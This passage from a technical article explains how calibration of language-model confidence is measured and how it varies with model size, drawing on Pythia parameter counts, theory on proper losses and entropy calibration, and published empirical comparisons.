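# Calibration and uncertainty in small and large language models, and how findings about model internals are tested across sizes

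## What calibration, confidence signals and model size mean

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the model is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. With reliable confidence levels, a system can answer some questions itself and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

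Language models range from about a million to many billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, and most research on calibration concerns the upper part of that range. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and left out smaller ones because they did poorly on many of the tasks. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, often uses models of a few million parameters because they take little compute to train and analyze.

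A researcher who wants to study a confidence-regulating mechanism in a model of 5 million parameters can't assume it exists there because a paper found it in a model of 7 billion. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports "entropy neurons", which change how spread out the output probabilities are while barely changing the top prediction, in models from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to LLaMA2 7B. That is encouraging, but GPT-2 Small is still about 25 times the size of the researcher's model. A second result is less encouraging. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of models of different sizes and tested whether accuracy on a task depends on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. The correlation appeared partway through training in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, and was largely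 absent in smaller ones. A researcher who tested only the smaller models could have correctly reported no effect in them, but would have been wrong to assume the same of larger models.

### Four measures

Take N answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to answer i, between 0 and 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is perfect if, for every value of c,

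$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c) = c.$$

This condition concerns only the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes it from a stricter condition that covers the probabilities of all possible answers. The top-answer version is the usual one for language models.

Nobody can check the condition at every exact value, since a confidence of 0.6137 may occur only once. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the mean gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

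$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins, while others use ten or fifteen bins of equal width. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten for the same signal on the same 842 questions. Small samples also introduce error.

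The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model reports c, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. The first term does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p, so reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected penalty. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one.

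The Brier score also equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when a signal sorts answers into better and worse groups. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns only ranking. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences $C^+$ and $C^-$. Then, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives it,

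$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^+ = C^-).$$

A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Researchers call this property discrimination.

A model that gives every answer 42% confidence and is right 42% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.42, so its ECE is zero. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied in confidence, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5.

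A second model also gets 420 of 1,000 questions right. It gives 90% confidence to 400 of its answers, of which 360 are right, and 10% to the other 600, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE alone cannot distinguish it from the first model. But its AUROC is 0.89, and its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the first model.

Real models come close to the first case. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, with a respectable-looking ECE of 0.068 but an AUROC of 0.509. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the same questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Its ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.030 after Shen fitted a correction curve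 to its scores, while its AUROC was 0.516. The correction could not have improved the AUROC because, as Shen proves, any strictly increasing adjustment of the scores preserves their ranking, which determines the AUROC. A low ECE from a tiny network, which very small image classifiers can also show, is therefore weak evidence of anything unless it is reported with a discrimination score.

Ghosh and colleagues report that ECE and the Brier score ranked two confidence signals in opposite orders. Across the Qwen2.5 family, models answered 28% of the 842 questions correctly. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.033 versus 0.068 for agreement among repeated answers, because it stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement had the lower Brier score, at 0.147 versus 0.171, and about twice the resolution, so it was the better signal overall.

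The Brier score can also mislead when models differ in size, because its uncertainty component depends on accuracy. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, scores 0.24 if it is right 42% of the time and 0.05 if it is right 5% of the time. A very small model that fails at nearly everything can therefore get a better Brier score than a larger one, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

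### Five places to read confidence from

None of these formulas specifies where the number c comes from. There are five common sources:

- Answer probability is the probability that the output layer assigns to the tokens of the answer. In a variant named P(True), the prompt shows the model its own answer and the researcher reads off the probability of the word "True".
- Stated confidence is a number or a phrase that the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is.
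- Disagreement among samples comes from putting the same question to the model several times with some randomness switched on. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups the answers by meaning and measures their spread over the groups.
- A trained head is a small added module that reads the model's internal states and learns, from a record of right and wrong answers, to predict success. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to give P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone.
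- Internal activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Researchers fit a probe, a simple classifier, to them, or measure single neurons directly.

These signals differ in how much compute and model access they need. Stated confidence needs only the text a model returns, sampling needs many runs per question, and the other three need an open model or at least its token probabilities. A head and a probe can look almost the same, but training a head may also change the underlying model, whereas training a probe leaves it frozen. A head can therefore take up capacity that the network would otherwise use for language modelling.

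The evidence suggests that the five confidence signals don't measure a single underlying quantity, although researchers often treat them as if they do. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the signals from sampling and probing. The sampling and probing signals agreed moderately with each other in most cases. A trend with model size in one signal is therefore weak evidence of a similar trend in another.

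Probes also differ in what they predict, so this needs checking. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, while many other probes predict whether the answer is right. If a model repeated the same mistake ten times, the first kind of probe would rate it as certain, while a good probe of the second kind would predict that the answer is wrong.

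Comparisons that include models with only a few million parameters have to rely mostly on answer probabilities and internal activations. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the smallest member of the Pythia family, warns that it will not respond to prompts as ChatGPT does because it has not been trained to follow instructions. Asking such a model how confident it is makes little sense. Even a 7-billion-parameter base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, used essentially two of the five confidence labels that Ghosh and colleagues offered it.

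### From the residual stream to a probability

Some of the later findings depend on how the network produces an answer probability, so the last steps are worth following.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector per token. The length of that vector is the model's width. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it; this running sum is the residual stream. The final normalisation follows the last layer and is usually LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The output layer, or unembedding, then multiplies the result by a second table to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

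The overall scale of the logits sets how confident the output is. With three tokens and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top token gets a probability of 0.87. Halving all three logits keeps that token on top but lowers its probability to 0.67. Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct an overconfident classifier, likewise divides every logit by one fitted number.

The final normalisation lets a network do something similar internally. A neuron can add length to the residual stream in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. This raises the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by, which shrinks everything else and brings the logits closer together. Stolfo and colleagues showed that entropy neurons work this way.

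### What counts as a parameter

The input and output embedding tables each have a row for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, the two tables can contain more parameters than all the layers between them.

The Pythia family shows this well, and many size comparisons use it. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group behind them, later added models of 14 and 31 million because interpretability researchers wanted smaller models. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order and with the same batch size. Each comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training. A parallel set trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training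 runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million, with different random starting weights and data order. At those sizes, researchers can therefore tell an effect of size from an accident of one run.

The control is good but incomplete. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the smallest models to 0.00012 in the largest. Depth and width also don't grow evenly with size, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 wider ones. Until 27 February 2026, the download address for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, served a copy trained on the deduplicated Pile, so earlier experiments may have compared it with larger models trained on different data.

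| Model | Layers | Width | Total parameters | Non-embedding parameters | Share in the two tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 14,067,712 | 1,189,888 | 92% |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 30,494,720 | 4,739,072 | 84% |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 70,426,624 | 18,915,328 | 73% |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 162,322,944 | 85,056,000 | 48% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 405,334,016 | 302,311,424 | 25% |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 1,011,781,632 | 805,736,448 | 20% |
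| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1,414,647,808 | 1,208,602,624 | 15% |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2,775,208,960 | 2,517,652,480 | 9% |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6,857,302,016 | 6,444,163,072 | 6% |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11,846,072,320 | 11,327,027,200 | 4% |

The first row is easy to reproduce. Each of Pythia-14M's two embedding tables holds 50,304 tokens at a width of 128, or 6,438,912 weights, so together they hold 12,877,824. The remaining 1,189,888 weights are the non-embedding parameters, which matches the model card. Counting these weights directly gives the same number. A layer of width d in this design has 12d² + 13d weights, or 198,272 at width 128, and six layers plus 256 weights in the final normalisation make 1,189,888.

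The d² term explains the last column of the table. The number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of the width, while the number in the embedding tables grows only in proportion to it, so embeddings hold most of the parameters in narrow models and a very small share in wide ones. Excluding embeddings therefore widens the size gap between models. From the smallest Pythia to the largest, the total count grows about 840-fold and the non-embedding count about 9,500-fold.

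Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring model size by the non-embedding parameter count for most analyses. That seems right for questions about what the layers can compute. But the count excludes the output table, which is used to compute every answer probability, so for calibration it would be sensible to report the model's width and vocabulary size as well.

"A few million parameters" is therefore ambiguous, because the researcher's figure of 5 million could include or exclude the model's embedding tables. With Pythia's vocabulary and separate input and output tables, a six-layer network of width 48 has 5.0 million parameters in total, but only about 170,000 outside the tables. Pythia-31M has roughly 5 million outside its tables, 28 times as many. The proportion of parameters in the tables is different again for models that have a vocabulary of a few thousand tokens or use one table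 for both input and output.

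## What theory predicts about calibration at different sizes

Training a language model to predict text can make it calibrated, even though calibration is not part of the objective. The theoretical conditions for this are fairly precise, and whether we should expect a model of a few million parameters to be calibrated depends on which of them it meets.

### Why cross-entropy favours calibration

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss would output the true probabilities, which are calibrated. No real model reaches that minimum, and small models stay furthest from it, so this fact alone explains little about the calibration of real models.

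A more useful argument considers only small improvements to a model's predictions. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to a set of predictions and 60% of them are right. If we score each prediction as right or wrong, the average cross-entropy is 0.696. It would have been 0.673 if the model had given 60%. This correction requires no new knowledge of the subject, only a simple rule that converts one number into another, so a well-trained model should already have learned it.

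Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a model making yes-or-no predictions is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule applied to its outputs alone would lower its expected loss. The condition doesn't require the model to be accurate, so a very small model can meet it.

They also give a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. It allows only corrections that change gradually with the model's output, because a few network layers can compute those. It also replaces ECE with smooth calibration error (smCE), a similar measure that doesn't jump when a prediction moves slightly. Let the gap be the largest reduction in Brier score that such a correction could achieve. Then

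$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \mathrm{gap} \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with different constants. Because of the square, a model that could improve its Brier score by only 0.01 may have a smooth calibration error as high as 0.1.

These results require that the network can represent the correction, that training finds it, and that lower loss on the training data means lower loss on new data. They do not include parameter count as a variable.

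Logistic regression can fail the first requirement. It passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, the input x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other, and the classes are equally common. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. The best S-curve rises steadily through the middle region, so most of its predictions there differ from the true probability. A constant prediction of one half would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher, so training moves away from it. A simple step-like function would correct the curve, but logistic regression cannot express it.

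A small transformer is much better placed to correct its outputs, since even Pythia-14M has six layers before its output and a final normalisation that gives it a way to rescale its logits. It is less clear whether it can spare the weights. Błasiok and colleagues also consider training that minimises the Brier score plus a penalty λ for each unit of added complexity. If any correction adds at most one unit, the resulting model has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. One can read λ as how much the same weights would lower the loss if the model used them for something else. That amount is presumably larger in a small model, which would weaken the guarantee without removing it.

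*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) relates calibration directly to network size. It considers the network with the lowest loss among those with n units, and whether that network is calibrated within every sizeable group of inputs that a small network of k units could pick out. If it is miscalibrated by more than √α on such a group, adding about k units would lower its loss by more than α. But the lowest loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as n grows, so it can fall by that much only a limited number of times. Calibration to within √α can therefore fail for at most (k + 2)/α values of n, or at most 1,200 network sizes when k = 10 and α = 0.01.

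The theorem doesn't identify those sizes, but they must be ones at which about ten more units would still lower the best achievable loss by more than 0.01. Extra units usually help most in very small networks. Pythia-14M already has 512 hidden units in the feed-forward part of each of its six layers, or 3,072 in all, and another ten would probably make little difference. A rough estimate therefore puts those sizes at tens or hundreds of units, well below most language models that researchers call tiny. The estimate is rough because the theorem covers yes-or-no predictions by plain feed-forward networks. It also concerns the best network of each size, which ordinary training may not find.

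### Training data and the generalisation gap

A network can also lower its training loss by memorising examples, which does nothing for its calibration on new ones. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, separate the two effects by splitting the calibration error on new data into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + |\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}|.$$

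This much is arithmetic. They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The ECE on the training set is usually close to zero, and the second term is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rates on new and training data. Together these give

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + |\mathrm{error}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{error}_{\text{train}}|.$$

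A model that is wrong on 2% of its training examples and 22% of new ones could have a test ECE of about 0.20. A much less accurate model, wrong on 60% of both training and new examples, should have a test ECE near zero.

Their experiments used image classifiers and a set of five million synthetic pictures. In one, a small vision transformer trained for 100 passes over a fixed set of images. Early on, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later it memorised the training set and became overconfident, and its test ECE rose until it was close to its test error. When the same kind of network trained on new images in every pass, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test error. The bound also held throughout training for several other architectures, including convolutional networks. The bound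 is an observed regularity in image models, and Carrell and colleagues say it is not universal.

They call the networks that saw new images "underparameterised", though these had as many parameters as the others. The term describes the amount of data relative to the model's capacity to memorise it. A language model trained in a single pass over its text is in the same position. Its loss on each passage is measured before it could have memorised that passage, so the loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new text.

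By this argument, small models should be less prone to miscalibration than large ones trained on the same data. Pythia-14M saw more than 20,000 training tokens per parameter, while the 12-billion-parameter model saw about 25, so the smaller model can hardly have memorised much of its training text. But this advantage depends on the training run. A researcher who trains a 5-million-parameter model for many passes over a small collection of stories may create a generalisation gap, and should compare the loss on training and held-out text before assuming good calibration.

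### Calibration over meanings

The argument so far covers single predictions, such as the next token. Most answers are longer and can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model's confidence that the answer is Paris is the total probability of all responses with that meaning, which its output layer doesn't compute.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. It groups the possible responses to a question by meaning. Semantic confidence, v, is the probability of the most likely group, which one can estimate by sampling many responses. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most likely meaning is right for 70% of the questions with v = 0.7.

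They prove that a model has this property exactly when a certain family of corrections cannot lower its cross-entropy loss. Each correction multiplies the probability of every response in the top group by a factor $e^{\tau(v)}$, which depends only on the semantic confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to apply the correction token by token:

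$$p'(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

Here $z_i$ is the next token, $z_{<i}$ is the response so far, and $g_i$ is the chance that the response will end up in the top group if $z_i$ comes next.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in Paris but should be 60% confident. Before rescaling, the correction multiplies the probability of a first token that commits the response to Paris by 0.643, and that of a token that rules Paris out by 1. It multiplies the probability of a neutral opening such as "The", which leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, by 0.75. Dividing all three multipliers by 0.75 makes the probabilities sum to one again, and the Paris responses now add up to 60%.

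To do this, the network must be able to work out v before it writes anything and $g_i$ at each step. It needs information only about what it is likely to answer, not about the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these quantities are available, a small circuit can apply the correction. The argument assumes that pretraining finds all such easy corrections, which the theorem about network sizes partly supports. It also requires questions that resemble the training data. It would not cover a test built from common misconceptions, for example, because the training text often gives the wrong answer.

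The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration in base models that can tell in advance how their answers will be distributed. Two common practices remove the guarantee:

- Instruction tuning often uses reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These methods don't minimise a proper scoring rule. A model that maximises reward does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however uncertain that answer is.
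- Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out its reasoning first. On a hard mathematics problem, the network usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, so it can't compute v at the start.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

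A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that their differences in calibration come from the training loss. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't have to ruin calibration if it keeps a proper loss.

Chain-of-thought also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, but it made base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses.

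Among base models that answered directly, calibration error showed no trend with size, and models of a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as the rest. Because developers rarely publish full training details, Nakkiran and colleagues also used accuracy as a broader proxy for scale, and again found no correlation with calibration error. On multiple-choice tests, larger models have been better calibrated, so the absence of a trend may be specific to confidence measured over meanings. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is still about 35 times the size of Pythia-14M.

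#### When a model cannot predict its own answers

Size can still matter indirectly, because a weaker model may be unable to predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to predict the model's own distribution of final answers directly from the question. The adapters that did this poorly belonged to models with high calibration error. Most of these cases involved chain-of-thought. The only direct-answer case was the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. The theory predicts this failure, but one case in one model family is weak evidence.

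For example, suppose a model gives its most common answer in 90% of samples on half its questions and in 30% of samples on the other half, and that answer is right 60% of the time in both halves. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, but its ECE is 0.30. If the model could tell the halves apart before answering, it would lower its loss by reducing its confidence on the first half and raising it on the second. If it couldn't, it would have to adjust both in the same way, which would raise the loss because the averages already match. Training would therefore leave the model miscalibrated on both halves.

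An even weaker model might not have this problem. If its answers barely depend on the question, their distribution is easy to predict, so the model could be calibrated at a very low confidence, with an AUROC near 0.5. Calibration error therefore need not rise steadily as models shrink, and it could be worst in models that have some skill but can't predict the results.

The problem doesn't arise when the whole answer is a single token, because the output layer then gives v directly. For a model with a few million parameters, the theory gives the best reason to expect calibration in single-token answer probabilities.

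### Entropy over long texts

Over hundreds of tokens, calibration becomes harder for models of every size. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study it by comparing two averages. Entropy, H, is the average of −ln p over text that the model writes, where p is the probability it gave to each token. Log loss, L, is the same average over text that people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if

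$$H = L,$$

and the calibration error is the difference between them. If entropy is too high, the model's text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive. This is a looser condition than the earlier ones, since it compares only overall averages.

Base models consistently become miscalibrated as they generate longer text. The entropy of their output starts close to their log loss on human text and then climbs with length, whereas the log loss stays flat or falls slightly. During training, a model always continues text written by people, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

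In principle, raising the probability of every complete text to a suitable power and rescaling would calibrate the entropy without increasing the log loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. With Pythia's vocabulary there are about $10^{4814}$ texts of 1,024 tokens, so no network could compute the sum directly. This is the logistic-regression problem on a far larger scale, and extra parameters don't obviously solve it. Cao and colleagues prove that a feasible procedure exists if one can train accurate predictors of a text's future entropy, but they regard it as impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

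#### The rare-token argument

Cao and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how fast the error should shrink with scale. The model is trained on m tokens, drawn independently from a distribution in which the token of rank i has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. A larger α means that rare tokens make up less of the data. At first, the model generates each token with probability proportional to how often it appeared in training. If the model generates a token that appeared only once, it "derails" and draws all later tokens from a more random distribution.

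If a model has a small chance q of derailing at each step, the probability that it has derailed by step t is about qt. Its average entropy therefore rises linearly with t, and the total excess entropy over a text is proportional to q.

It remains to find q. Tokens seen about once in m draws are those with a probability near 1/m, and setting $1/i^{\alpha}$ proportional to 1/m puts them at ranks around $m^{1/\alpha}$. The number of such tokens grows at the same rate. Each makes up 1/m of the training data, so

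$$q \propto \frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m} = m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

At α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so ten times the data cuts the error to about 0.46 of its previous value, and a tenfold reduction takes about 1,000 times the data. At α = 1.114 the exponent is about −0.10, so ten times the data cuts the error only to about 0.79 of its previous value, and a tenfold reduction takes about ten billion times the data. More data adds examples of the rare tokens already seen, but it also introduces new rare tokens.

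#### Measured exponents

Cao and colleagues then measured entropy calibration in four families of base models: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. The table compares the exponents predicted from each dataset's word frequencies with those fitted to calibration error against model size.

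| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests (code) | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Calibration improves with size on code and hardly at all on ordinary prose, which broadly fits the formula. But three datasets are too few to establish it, and two of them behave almost identically. The formula also predicts that error on Wikipedia grows with scale, but no model family clearly shows this. That prediction deserves little weight because the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary and fails when α is below 1.

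The formula also concerns the amount of data, while the experiment varied model size. Cao and colleagues apply the formula to size by assuming that larger models are trained on more data, but every model in the Pythia family was trained on the same text. The Pythia exponents therefore measure the effect of size but don't directly test the rare-token argument. The better exponents of the newer families may come from changes in training data, as Cao and colleagues suggest, though the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

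Large models can nevertheless write long, coherent texts, because their users and developers suppress the excess entropy. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, which reduces entropy and makes the text less varied, but raises the log loss. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar across model sizes. Instruction tuning generally had the same effect as lowering the temperature, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

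The smallest model in these measurements had 410 million parameters. If the Pythia trends continued down to Pythia-14M, its error on prose would be about the same as that of the larger Pythia models. Its error on code would be about twice that of the 410-million-parameter model if we extrapolate by total parameters, and nearly three times if we extrapolate by non-embedding parameters. But the trends may not continue. An earlier theoretical bound that Cao and colleagues cite allows the entropy at step t to drift from the log loss by up to $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$, where ε measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution. A very small model has a larger ε, so its entropy could drift further even on text with no rare tokens.

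## Answer probabilities in released models of different sizes

In theory, single-token answer probabilities are the confidence signal most likely to be calibrated in a small model. Many groups have measured them in released models and have usually concluded that larger language models are better calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) lists four papers from 2022 to 2025 that reached this conclusion. Earlier work on neural networks had found the opposite.

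### Early networks got worse with size

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, an old five-layer design, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When they varied the ResNet's depth and width separately, larger networks made fewer errors but had a substantially higher expected calibration error (ECE).

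They argue that once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident, and that larger networks can become more confident still. During training, the 110-layer network's loss on test images began to rise even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. This is the memorisation that Carrell and colleagues later studied, so the result doesn't carry over to a language model trained in a single pass.

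Text classifiers showed a weaker version of the pattern. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested four classifiers on three tasks: whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and which of four endings fits a description (SWAG). They also tested the SWAG classifiers on HellaSWAG, a harder set of endings not used in training. The table gives each classifier's ECE, averaged over five training runs.

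| Model | Parameters | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 382,000 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.404 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.196 |
| BERT | 110 million | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

Only the word vectors in the first two models were pretrained. ESIM, the larger of the two, had a higher ECE on all three original tasks, but only by 0.003 to 0.010. This is weak evidence of a size effect, especially as the models also differ in design. On HellaSWAG, both models answered about 32% of the questions correctly, but ESIM's ECE was half the other model's.

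BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on large text collections before being trained on the tasks. Both are far larger than ESIM, yet they had a lower ECE on every task except SNLI, so the earlier pattern did not hold with pretraining. RoBERTa also had a lower ECE than BERT on all three original tasks, although Desai and Durrett list the two at the same size. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text and for more steps, which suggests that how a model is trained can change its calibration even when its size stays the same.

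Among pretrained classifiers, the effect of size depends on the test data. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) reports that smaller models were about as well calibrated as larger ones, and often better, on data like their training set. On unfamiliar data, the larger models tended to be better calibrated. Other differences in the data, such as language, can matter more than size. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) reports that five models trained on English questions had an average ECE of 0.07 in English and about 0.18 in eleven other languages. Llama 2 7B was about as well calibrated as two much smaller models.

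### Multiple-choice questions from 800 million to 52 billion parameters

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. The prompts labelled each answer option with a letter, and confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. On BIG Bench, a large public collection of tasks, ECE fell as model size increased in almost all cases. It also fell when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on hard logic questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions.

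This good calibration depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

Accuracy also rose with size, so better calibration might be a by-product of accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a comparison between tasks doesn't show why models of different sizes differ in calibration on the same task.

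They left out smaller models because those models did poorly on many of the tasks, which helps explain why there is less evidence below about a billion parameters. ECE is not very informative for a model that is only guessing, as Shen's result for Gemma3-1B showed.

P(True) generally improved with size too, but small models had an easier task than large ones when grading their own answers, because small models' answers were easier for models of every size to classify as right or wrong. On a set of programming problems, Brier scores didn't improve with size, because the small models' programs were almost always wrong.

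### The Pythia family from 70 million to 12 billion parameters

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to smaller sizes with eight Pythia models. The results varied by task.

The first task was next-token prediction on 100,000 samples from held-out parts of the Pile. ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed only slightly between the smallest and largest models. The theory predicts this result for models trained in a single pass and tested on the same kind of text.

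The second task used Wikipedia text in which the names of people, places and other entities were marked. Each model predicted the first token of a name, and both accuracy and calibration improved strongly with model size.

The two results are compatible because a model can be well calibrated over all tokens but poorly calibrated on a difficult subset. Suppose names make up a tenth of a text, and a model gives 50% confidence to every prediction. If it is right on 55% of the other tokens and 5% of the names, its overall accuracy is 50% and its ECE is zero. On the names alone, its ECE is 0.45. To correct this, the model's confidence has to depend on whether a name is coming next and how likely the model is to predict that name correctly. A larger model can presumably make more of these distinctions, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

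The third task was MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. All eight models scored only slightly above chance. But as size increased, ECE fell steadily and the confidence values became lower and less spread out. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own capability.

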